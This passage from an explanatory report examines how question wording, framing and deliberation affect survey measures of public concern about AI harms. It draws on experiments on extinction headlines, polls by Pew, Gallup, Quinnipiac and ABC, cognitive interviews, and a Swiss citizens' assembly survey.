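A frame can change what people believe, such as how likely they think mass unemployment is. It can also remind them of a harm they already believed in. Finally, it can encourage agreement, because people tend to go along with a statement that they have just read or that sounds hard to reject.

*Appendix C* of a 2019 survey report from the Centre for the Governance of AI includes an experiment that varied whether people were asked if AI, robots or both "should be carefully managed". Almost anyone would want a powerful technology to be carefully managed, so agreement is weak evidence of how much harm people expect, whichever version they saw.

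The formula can represent all three effects with one extra term:

*A* = *w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × *s* + *d*

*A* is the answer a person gives, and *d* is how far a wish to agree moves that answer from her real level of concern. This invented example shows three ways a frame can raise her answer from 4 to 5.

| What the frame changes | *p* | *s* | *w* | *d* | Answer (*A*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
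| Nothing (no frame) | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Her belief about society | 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| What she has in mind | 2 | 6 | 0.25 | 0 | 5 |
| Her wish to agree | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

A pollster who asks only about overall concern cannot tell these apart. Separate questions about harm to oneself and to society would help, because a new belief should change one of those answers, while a change in *w* should change neither. Reversing the statement helps to detect a tendency to agree regardless of content. Someone who agrees that AI is dangerous, but would also have agreed that it is safe, is mostly being agreeable. Asking people again weeks later also helps, since the effect of a reminder should fade faster than a belief.

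### Headlines about human extinction

Some critics worry that talk of *existential risk*, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using the three experiments with 10,800 people mentioned earlier. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, an online panel, in samples balanced for gender and ideology.

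Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risk, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

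The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating, compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all of them were false, about three or four would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

| Harm | What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
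|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | AI's capability to cause it | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| Existential | AI's capability to cause it | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| Immediate | AI's capability to cause it | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Immediate | AI's capability to cause it | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Immediate | Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate | Impact if it happened | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

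Only one result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. They may have been comparing those harms with extinction rather than changing their minds, since a biased hiring program looks minor next to the end of humanity. The drop did not recur in Study 3, where the published effect and its *p*-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40. Any real drop was therefore probably smaller than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. However, Study 3 had no British participants, and half of those in Study 2 were British.

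The headlines in Study 1 covered only existential threats, but they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by about two-thirds as much as they raised ratings for existential ones. A general feeling that AI is dangerous would probably explain this better than a specific new belief about extinction. Part of the rise for existential risk could also be participants agreeing with the case made in the five articles they had just read.

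People rated immediate harms above existential ones for capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they saw, but rated the two about equally for impact. A poll that asks which AI outcome would be worst may therefore produce a different ranking from one that asks which is most likely, and the choice of question probably affects the topline result more than the headlines respondents have recently read. These ratings all concern what AI will do in the world, so they cannot show whether someone who worries about job losses is worried about losing her own job.

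Ratings also let people call every harm serious, but a government with a limited budget has to choose which harms to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the result weighs against distraction in individuals but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Officials could neglect present harms even if the public still cared about them.

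Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because they don't connect to people's own lives. They report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. These harms are more personal than extinction, but they are also more familiar, more immediate and, for many people, easier to believe. To isolate the effect of the personal connection, a researcher would have to keep the harm the same and change only the victim, for instance by comparing a message about AI taking "your job" with one about AI taking "jobs in this country".

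### Human-like language and frightening content

Many critics object to describing AI in human terms because they expect this to distort public views. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They randomly assigned Americans on Prolific to read seven or eight pages of news articles, press releases and white papers, either about large language models or about the recommendation systems that choose what people see on sites such as YouTube. Half of those texts described AI in human terms. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think", while its counterpart referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

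For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the evidence favoured little or no effect of the language, and for the other it was inconclusive. The outcomes included views on who is responsible for harm, whether humans will lose control of AI, and whether AI is good or bad for society. With 718 people, the comparison could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers dropped participants who failed a reading test, which removed 19% of those given the plain text about language models and 12.5% of those given the human-like one. Dropping people after they have read different texts can make random groups less alike, but a gap of this size is unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

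Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's impact on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here they measure the strength of the evidence for a change in opinion, not its size. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinion of AI's impact had changed than if it had not. For confidence in safety testing, they were about 37 times more likely.

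These two results are weaker than they look, because the researchers compared this group only with its own earlier answers. The questions about safety testing were different before and after the reading, so the later questions may themselves have produced more doubt. The question about society was identical both times, but participants who had just read three alarming articles could easily guess how their answer was expected to change, and some may have answered accordingly.

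The evidence on whether these readers became more afraid of losing control of AI was inconclusive, and their views on AI replacing workers changed little or not at all. They seem to have become gloomier about AI overall without clearly changing their forecasts of particular harms. That looks more like a change in what they had in mind, or a wish to agree, than a new belief about how the harm would happen. The paper also reports "strong evidence" that these readers' own writing about AI became more human-like, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and the paper calls a factor of 2.9 weak.

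Describing what AI can do has a clearer effect than using human-sounding verbs. In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, with 400 people each, that varied how autonomous and how interdependent AI seemed. Participants believed more in conspiracy theories about AI when it seemed more autonomous and less interdependent. The team repeated one of the experiments with 400 Americans and 397 people in China and found similar results.

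In most cases, perceived threat to society statistically accounted for the effect. This suggests that the descriptions changed a belief about AI, which then changed how dangerous it seemed for everyone. But only the descriptions were randomly assigned. People already prone to conspiracy theories may also have been quicker to see a threat, so the role of perceived threat is less certain than the overall effect.

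A much smaller experiment points the same way. In *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception*, which had 170 participants, those who read about social networks on which AI agents talk only to each other saw AI as more of an existential threat. The effect was larger among heavy users of AI. If that holds up, analysts can't infer from heavy users' lower pessimism in polls that they are harder to alarm. But with about 85 people in each half of the sample, only a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations or more would be statistically significant. Comparing the effect between heavy and light users with the same precision would take about four times as many people.

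### Messages about bias

The experiments described so far used texts about harm to society at large. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners from the FrameWorks Institute, a US think tank that studies communication, focuses on harm to particular groups, especially Black, Hispanic and low-income communities. It draws on three online experiments that the institute ran with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Many participants therefore answered before ChatGPT was released.

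Participants either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or read nothing, then rated their agreement with a series of statements. The table shows the change in average agreement compared with people who read nothing.

| Message | Statement | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI "echoes" society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75% |
| AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50% |
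| AI "amplifies" society's biases | AI is unbiased | −3.99% |
| AI "amplifies" society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57% |
| People are involved at every stage of AI (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.42% and −6.23% |

The changes are modest. If people who read nothing scored 60 out of 100, a rise of 6.5% would take the score to about 64. The smallest change in the table was not statistically significant, and the rise of 3.57% was significant only at the 10% level. The institute also tested many messages, including 14 in the last experiment alone. If researchers compared each of those 14 with the control group on five outcomes, about three or four of the 70 comparisons would look significant by chance.

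Some of these results are also close to a test of whether people remember what they have just read, because the messages said that biased AI causes "real harm" and the questionnaire then asked whether it causes harm. Repetition can't fully explain the results, since both "echo" messages mentioned real harm and the one about power had the larger effect. But the institute compared each message only with the control group, so the advantage of mentioning power is uncertain.

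The experiments asked about support for audits, limits on data and other rules, but the figures that the FrameWorks Institute published to back its recommendations cover only what people understand about AI. Someone designing a public input process therefore can't tell from these figures whether participants who learn that biased software can harm their neighbours become more likely to want a new law.

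The guide also reports that defining AI as a computer process without consciousness moved people away from fears of a takeover. That would directly affect which harms people put first, but the evidence comes largely from interviews and six focus groups with 36 people in total. The institute did assign five definitions at random in a pilot survey of 250 people, but everyone saw a definition, so the overall improvement in their understanding could partly reflect answering the same nine questions twice.

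### Forecast dates and wordings of a pause

A forecast tests belief more cleanly because it gives people a specific claim to accept or reject. UC Merced (2025) credits the job-forecast experiment mentioned earlier to the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In that experiment, randomly assigned groups of roughly 610 people read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or read no forecast.

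Participants who read an early date did not expect job losses meaningfully sooner than the others did, according to UC Merced. If a forecast does not change people's expectations about timing, any extra worry is more likely to come from being reminded of the subject. The university's article is inconsistent about worry. It first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but worry rose significantly only among participants who read the 2060 date.

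Wording can matter even less when the question is about a concrete proposal. In 2023, YouGov tried three wordings of a question about a six-month pause in AI development, and 58%, 61% and 60% of Americans supported it. With 1,000 people answering each version, chance could produce differences of up to about 4 points. The results date from soon after GPT-4 appeared and do not show how many people would support a pause today, but they are some evidence that small changes of wording have little effect on answers to a clear policy question. They also do not show whether people wanted a pause for their own sake or for other people's.

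### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured people's views within minutes after they read the material. Hoes and Gilardi report no later round of questions. Hou and colleagues tested each participant in a single session, but note that repeated exposure over months could have effects that cannot be seen in one session.

The two-month follow-up by Battiston and colleagues is the best evidence on how long these effects last. It found no remaining effect of the fictional politician's statements on policy views. If the 2,991 returning participants were spread evenly over the four groups, the follow-up could have missed an effect smaller than about 5 percentage points. It is therefore good evidence that the pessimistic statement's original effect of 6.7 points shrank, but half of that effect might have remained.

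A short-lived effect can still distort a consultation, because people usually answer straight after reading the organisers' material. A paragraph about extinction above a list of harms could raise the rating for extinction, and the published percentages would still include that increase after the effect on participants had faded.

Organisers can measure the effect of wording by experimenting within the consultation. California, for example, could have asked a random half of its participants how AI would affect "you" and the other half how it would affect "us". It could then have published both percentages and, a month later, asked both halves the same neutral question. If their answers still differed, the wording would have changed what people believed. If not, it would probably have changed only whom they were thinking about, or how readily they agreed, when they filled in the form.

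## Comparisons across polls, and interviews about what respondents meant

Published polls about AI differ from one another more than the versions of a question in a split-ballot experiment do. Only some offer a neutral answer, and some ask how likely a harm is while others ask how much it worries people. Comparing polls gives weaker evidence than randomly assigning respondents to different wordings, because the polls' dates, samples and earlier questions also differ, but it shows how much headlines about the same public can differ.

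### Neutral answers in five American polls

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published on Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five surveys from between March and October 2026. Roser included only probability samples. As a warning about opt-in polls, Roser cites one in which a fifth of American adults below the age of 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Only 3% did so when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel.

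The five AI questions asked about slightly different things. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports whether people think AI does more harm than good. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's impact on the United States over ten years, and ABC News and its partners asked about its impact on society. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about "your day-to-day life".

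| Poll | Date in 2026 | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Negative answers for each positive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June | 52% | 37% | 9% | 5.8 |
| Gallup | May | 39% | 52% | 9% | 4.3 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | 39% | 35% | 18% | 2.2 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March | 55% | not offered | 34% | 1.6 |
| ABC News | October | 57% | not offered | 42% | 1.4 |

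Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in every poll, as Roser emphasises, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the format. Neutral options seem to attract mostly people who would otherwise answer positively. Gallup's figures would match the ABC poll's if 18 of the 52 points in the neutral group moved to "bad" and 33 to "good". This is only a rough guide, because the two polls were five months apart and worded differently. Still, a minister who reads that 9% of Americans think AI does more good than harm could easily conclude that it has almost no supporters, even though 42% call it good for society when they have to choose.

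The negative lead is less consistent when polls ask about people's own lives. In the ABC poll, people were almost evenly split on whether AI was good or bad for them. Quinnipiac also asked a personal question, but negative answers led by 21 points in March. They still led by 19 points in September, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In an April poll for Fox News, voters who thought AI hurt people's daily lives outnumbered those who thought it helped by only 5 points, according to Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026).

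The Quinnipiac and ABC polls both found that Americans lean negative about AI's effect on the country, but their results differ on whether Americans lean negative about its effect on themselves. Differences in how the polls were conducted or worded could have contributed. Quinnipiac interviewed people by phone and asked what AI *will* do, while ABC asked people online whether AI *is* good or bad for them.

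A change of wording also makes the trend in Pew's results harder to interpret. Roser notes that people who were more concerned than excited outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. But in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a definition that mentioned recognising speech or pictures. Those examples may have made AI sound less threatening, so part of the rise could come from the change of wording. The later results are easier to compare, and between June 2025 and June 2026 the more concerned group grew only from 50% to 52%.

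### Concern and excitement as separate feelings

The share of Americans who say they are "concerned" about AI depends partly on whether a poll lets them say they are excited as well. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about the two feelings separately and found that 80% were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people must have been both. Pew asked people to weigh one feeling against the other, and 52% were more concerned than excited.

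About a week after Quinnipiac's poll, YouGov (2026) showed 1,099 American citizens a list of feelings about AI and let them tick as many as they liked. Only 47% ticked "concerned", 33 points lower than in Quinnipiac's poll, and 54% ticked "cautious". A likely reason for the gap is that a mildly worried person counts as "somewhat concerned" on Quinnipiac's scale but can tick "cautious" on YouGov's list and leave "concerned" blank. YouGov's use of an opt-in panel is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

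All three figures describe roughly the same public within about three months. None of them reveals whom people were concerned for.

### Extinction as a worry, a risk and a priority

The results diverge even more for human extinction. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In October, 33% of respondents to the ABC News poll said the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction. Extinction ranked last among the risks that ABC News reported, behind AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%), and rising inequality (54%). Accurate news reports on the two polls could therefore give different impressions of how worried Americans are about extinction.

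Much of the 40-point difference comes from which answers the pollsters counted. Only 38% told Quinnipiac they were *very* concerned, which is close to the ABC figure. Another 35% were somewhat concerned. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might well be somewhat concerned but probably wouldn't call the risk high. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, and a war could do that without killing everyone.

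Roser restates the 73% as the share who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The 73% probably do believe this, but many of the 25% who were not concerned may believe it too and think the risk is too small or too distant to worry about.

Asking voters which issues matter most to them produces a lower figure again. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. Of these, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Because 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI, only about one in 13 of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two.

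Concluding that voters don't care goes too far. They had only two choices, and a person who fears AI may still put her rent and her mother's medical bills first, particularly if she thinks politicians can do something about those. Some people may also have called extinction likely without thinking much about it. The survey does show that pollsters cannot assume people who make a frightening forecast want the government to put AI ahead of other problems.

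Extinction is unusual because it would harm the respondent and everyone else alike. If someone expects it within her lifetime, she should rate the risk to herself and to humanity the same. She can rate the risk to humanity higher without contradicting herself only if she expects to die first, so pollsters need to ask when respondents think extinction would happen to interpret their answers.

Politics also affects the answers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this concern in 2023. By 2026, the share was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. Human extinction would affect both groups equally, so personal stakes can hardly explain the new gap. Liberals may have become more worried about the technology itself, or less willing to trust the people in charge of it.

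### Likelihood, impact and the list of harms

Some researchers ask about likelihood and impact separately. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) had 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts rate both for 18 risks, ranging from loss of privacy and economic instability to the collapse of civilisation. Both groups rated existential risks as much less likely than the others but considerably more damaging, so here too the ranking depends on whether a pollster asks about likelihood or impact.

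The expert results should be treated with some caution, because only 120 of the 8,000 machine-learning authors the researchers emailed took part. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did. They were especially worried about deliberate misuse, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons. Similarly, when Quinnipiac made people choose in its September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

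Multiplying the two ratings is a natural way to combine them, and it gives the expected harm. But survey scales have a highest answer, which can change how the harms rank. In the invented example below, someone gives her honest beliefs about three harms, first in units with no upper limit and then as ratings out of 10.

| Harm | Chance | Harm if it happens (units) | Chance × units | Harm if it happens (out of 10) | Chance × rating |
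|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread AI scams | 95% | 1 | 0.95 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Mass unemployment | 40% | 10 | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Human extinction | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |

She thinks extinction would be 100 times as bad as mass unemployment, but she can score it as only slightly worse on the rating scale. Extinction therefore comes first in one calculation and last in the other, although her beliefs are the same. But on the unlimited scale, her ranking would change if she put the chance of extinction at 0.1% instead of 1%, a difference few people can judge with any confidence. Extinction's expected harm would fall from 10 to 1, and mass unemployment would come first.

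*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) covered many more possibilities. The researchers recruited 1,100 people in Germany, matched to the population on characteristics such as age and education. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, so each statement received about 230 sets of ratings. Respondents most expected that AI would drive cars independently, that criminals would misuse it and that it would learn faster than humans. They rated misuse by criminals, supervision of people's private lives and AI determining warfare as the riskiest.

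Across the 71 statements, how likely people thought something was did not correlate significantly with how risky they thought it was (*r* = 0.15). The list included hopeful statements as well as threatening ones, so likelihood and risk could still be related among the harms alone. Even so, a government could not use a survey of which uses of AI Germans expect to work out which ones they consider dangerous.

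In the same study, Brauner and colleagues asked for ratings of personal risk and harm to society, found that the two correlated at 0.928, and dropped the social rating from their analysis as nearly redundant. That correlation is far higher than the 0.55 in the Swiss deepfake data, and on its face it suggests that Germans barely distinguish harm to themselves from harm to society.

The answer labels offer a simpler explanation. The personal scale ran from "low-risk" to "high-risk", without mentioning the respondent, while the social scale ran from "socially harmful" to "socially harmless". Many people may therefore have rated risk in general on the personal scale. Even if they had rated risk to themselves, a correlation of 0.928 between the personal and social ratings could exist alongside a large gap between them.

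Which harms rank highest also depends on which ones the pollster lists. Annenberg asked whether AI's impact would be positive or negative in 13 areas, six of them in summer 2026 and the other seven in the spring. The most people (69%) expected a negative impact on personal privacy and data security, followed by children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Extinction wasn't on the list, so it couldn't be ranked. Balara reports that in the Fox News poll, 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy, 56% said it hurts job creation and 42% said it hurts the national economy. Those three were in the same order in Annenberg's results, which suggests that rankings are fairly stable when pollsters ask a similar question about similar harms.

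Open questions don't limit respondents to a list of risks. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans short scenarios based on reported incidents, each involving a fictional AI tool. In one, a person cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks a chatbot for nut-free recipes. Participants named a wide range of risks, although earlier research had suggested that most people know of only a few societal ones. They readily recognised errors in a chatbot's output but often missed problems that begin earlier, such as in how developers collect data.

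Li and colleagues also describe a study of AI image generators by Oppenlaender and colleagues. Its participants knew about societal risks such as job losses but were "oblivious" to personal ones, such as legal trouble over copyright. People may therefore also rate the danger to themselves as low because nobody has told them what it is. If so, a scenario that describes the danger should narrow the gap between personal and societal ratings.

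### Answers that do not follow personal circumstances

When a question mentions neither "you" nor "society", the pattern of answers can suggest what people had in mind. In the ABC poll, similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality. Answers differed much more by political party, with 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans seeing a high risk. If people had been thinking mainly of their own finances, answers should have differed more by income.

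Quinnipiac's March poll shows the same for jobs. Among employed people, 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers expected AI to reduce job opportunities, though AI probably does not threaten both kinds of work equally. The differences by age fit better with the idea that people were answering about their own prospects. The share expecting fewer opportunities was 81% in Generation Z, whose careers have hardly begun, and 57% among people born before 1946, most of whom have retired. But young people also know more about AI and read different news, which could explain the age difference even if none of them were thinking about their own prospects.

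### Asking people what they were thinking about

A more direct way to learn what respondents meant is to ask them in a *cognitive interview*. The University of Michigan describes this as an interview in which a person answers a survey question and then explains how and why they answered as they did. Researchers usually interview a small number of deliberately chosen people to find faults in a questionnaire before the main survey. These interviews can reveal different ways people understand a question, but they can't show how common each one is.

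Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI* describes an attempt to do this on a larger scale. On 30 October 2025 the firm asked 500 American adults, matched to the census, whether they agreed that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks", wording taken from an Ipsos poll. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing when they answered.

Most respondents had been thinking of generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, and others of voice assistants, fitness trackers or something futuristic. More importantly, they differed in whose benefits and drawbacks they considered. Most thought only about effects on individuals, such as whether AI saved them time. The other 36% considered at least some effects on society.

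| What people considered | Share of sample | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual effects only | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 20% |

The topline is a weighted average of the two groups:

0.64 × 62 + 0.36 × 31 ≈ 51% agreed

0.64 × 10 + 0.36 × 39 ≈ 20% disagreed

These match the published totals apart from rounding. The 31-point difference in agreement between the groups is also too large to be chance. Its margin of error is roughly 9 points, given about 180 people in the smaller group and about 320 in the larger.

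The same arithmetic shows what the topline would be with a different mixture. Let *m* be the share who consider society. Then

agreement = 62 − 31 × *m*

disagreement = 10 + 29 × *m*

If *m* were 60% instead of 36%, about 43% would agree and 27% would disagree. Second Raven predicts "a sharp reversal in net opinion" as AI spreads into hiring, policing and elections and more people think about society. By its own figures, though, disagreement would overtake agreement only if *m* exceeded about 87% (52/60).

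Even that is not a forecast, because it assumes that people who start to think about society will answer like those who already do. Those who already do may, for example, follow the news more closely, trust companies less or have jobs in which AI is less useful. If so, prompting the others to think about society might hardly change their answers.

The order of the questions also makes the answers harder to interpret, because participants gave their verdict first and their reasons afterwards. Someone who has just said that AI does more good than harm will naturally mention a benefit, such as the emails it writes for them, while someone who has said the opposite needs a drawback and may mention unemployment. The published percentages imply that about 69% of those who disagreed mentioned society, compared with about 22% of those who agreed. That could mean that thinking about society makes people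 sceptical, or that sceptical people explain their view by talking about society. Researchers could separate these explanations through random assignment, as in the framing experiments, by asking half the sample to consider society before they answer and checking whether fewer of them agree.

Individual and societal effects are also hard to separate. Second Raven counted privacy as a societal concern, but reports that people often tied it to their own intrusive experiences. Job losses were the most common societal concern, and people who mention them may be thinking of the country, a relative or themselves. The firm does not explain how it sorted the interviews, and a stricter definition of "society" might reduce the 36% considerably.

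Second Raven presents its results as the explanation for why two 2025 polls differed. Ipsos found that 42% of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks and 41% the reverse, while Pew found 50% more concerned than excited and 10% more excited than concerned. But Second Raven did not ask Pew's question, so it has no evidence that Pew's respondents were thinking more about society. Its own result of 50% to 20% is also far from the Ipsos result, although the statement was the same. That difference may come from the samples or from how many people took a neutral answer, and neither has much to do with whether people were thinking about society. The words "products and services" may also have steered people towards things they use themselves, so the 36% may not apply to questions about AI in general.

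The firm also has a commercial interest. It promotes AI-assisted interviewing, and its article concludes that ordinary polls mislead policymakers and that such interviews would help. This doesn't justify dismissing the numbers, but researchers without that interest would need to repeat the study before the 36% could be treated as an established fact about Americans.

### Gallup's interviews in four countries

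Interviews conducted independently of Second Raven support its basic point, though not its percentages. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe how Gallup tested questions for a survey in more than 140 countries. In November and December 2025, local interviewers spoke to 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, including some who had never used AI. Gallup runs the AI part of the survey with Microsoft, which sells AI products, but it used the interviews to fix problems in the questionnaire rather than to sell a method.

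As in the American study, people mostly took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". An abstract definition of AI confused people more than it helped them, so Gallup replaced it with common uses and the names of tools that people in each country would know. This makes the answers easier to compare, but it may encourage people to think about the tools they use rather than, for instance, the software a bank uses to judge their loan application.

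Participants had the most trouble answering whether AI made them feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. One Indian participant called herself 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Some people wanted to give one answer for themselves and another for everyone else. A British participant was "not so worried" personally but worried about jobs, especially for people early in their careers. A South African said AI could "very easily replace me" but might also make the world better for everybody.

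The British participant resembles the dentist in the earlier example, who felt safe but feared for others, and the South African resembles the translator, who feared mainly for herself. Some interview respondents distinguish personal from collective harm without being prompted.

Gallup replaced the choice between hope and worry with separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry. The Indian participant can now report more than one feeling, but a yes to "worried" still does not separate worry for oneself from worry for others.

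## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Someone answering an ordinary poll may never decide whether she is speaking for herself or for everyone. Members of a citizens' assembly or a deliberative poll have days to decide, and they have to explain their views to people whose lives are unlike theirs. Supporters of these methods often claim that this turns members' private preferences into judgments about the common good.

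### The common good and self-interest

The political theorists Thompson and Guttmann write in *The purpose of deliberative democracy, part 3* that one purpose of deliberation is "to encourage public-spirited perspectives on public issues". The usual explanation for how it does this is that members have to give each other reasons. A member who says that a rule would protect her salary gives the others no reason to vote for it, so she looks for reasons they share and may come to believe them.

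Jane Mansbridge and colleagues disputed part of this in *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy* (2010), arguing that self-interest has a legitimate place in deliberation as long as fairness to others limits how far people pursue it. A group can hardly work out what is good for everyone without hearing what each person stands to lose. If the call-centre worker from the earlier example may speak only about the country, the other members may never learn what losing his job would do to him. The dentist would sound more public-spirited, partly because her job is safe.

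On this view, an assembly has not failed if its members talk about their own jobs. But if the rules or the atmosphere discourage such talk, members with personal motives will learn to present them as concern for the country, and readers of the transcript will not be able to tell which members are doing this.

If deliberation does make people more public-spirited, their conclusions are harder to use as a measure of public opinion. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on empathy and common interest* notes that citizens whose values have changed in this way may be working in the public interest, but are arguably no longer representative of the public. A minister could still take their advice, but should not expect voters who missed the discussion to agree with it.

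### What data would show a change of motive

Wang, Fishkin and Luskin (2020), in *Does Deliberation Increase Public‐Spiritedness?*, trace the idea that deliberation makes people more public-spirited to Tocqueville and Mill, and say that it had attracted much speculation but little research. In their version, deliberation should make people more supportive of policies that help the community "even at some possible cost to themselves". The cost is essential because even self-interested people can support a policy that costs them nothing.

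Suppose an assembly considers a tax on everyone's pay to retrain people who lose work to AI. Half its members have jobs that AI threatens, and half have safe jobs. The table gives invented figures for how many support the tax before the assembly, and two possible results afterwards.

| | Threatened jobs | Safe jobs | All members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| After, if job security stops mattering | 70% | 70% | 70% |
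| After, if everyone likes the tax more | 85% | 55% | 70% |

Overall support rises by 15 points in both cases. If job security stops mattering, people in safe jobs end up supporting the tax as much as the people it is most likely to help. If support rises equally in both groups, the 30-point difference between them remains, and members may simply have learned that retraining works.

If that difference disappeared, the reason would still be unclear. Members who thought their jobs were safe might have heard an expert say otherwise, so the organisers would need to ask about personal risk again at the end. They would also need a control group that did not deliberate, in case the news had changed people's minds in the meantime.

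Another possibility is that members' views converge because they have spent a weekend together. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues describe claims that small groups make attitudes more alike, push them towards an extreme or let some members dominate. Any of these effects could change support for the tax without making anyone more public-spirited.

### The Swiss survey

In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers first wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents aged 16 and over, and 734 of them completed a questionnaire. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the answers, including four on work.

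| Question | Answer counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "How concerned are you" about job losses linked to automation? | Very or extremely | 59% |
| Will AI "create more jobs than they eliminate in Switzerland"? (asked about "AI and automation") | Probably or certainly not | 50% |
| Will "your own job (or professional field)" be "replaced or deeply transformed by AI" within five years? | Rather or very likely | 34% |
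| What should Switzerland prioritise in AI policy? (up to two choices) | Preventing unemployment and supporting workers | 9.1% of all answers |

The questions behind the 59% and 34% figures do not match, so the difference may not be a personal-societal gap, though it resembles those in American and German surveys of workers. One question measured how worried people were about job losses without specifying whose, so some may have been thinking of their own jobs. The other measured how likely people thought a change to their own job was, and a deep transformation could be welcome.

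The 34% also understates the share of workers who expect such a change, because it is a share of all respondents, including the 12% who had no job. Without them, the figure is about 39% (34/88). The question about jobs in Switzerland is a better comparison because it also calls for a forecast, and half of respondents gave a pessimistic answer. That leaves a gap of about 11 points, though some of that half may have expected AI to create exactly as many jobs as it eliminates.

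The 9.1% for protecting workers is a share of answers, and most people gave two. The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that 68% of people chose data protection, which made up 36.4% of answers. That implies about 1.87 answers per person (68/36.4), so about 17% of people chose protecting workers (9.1 × 1.87).

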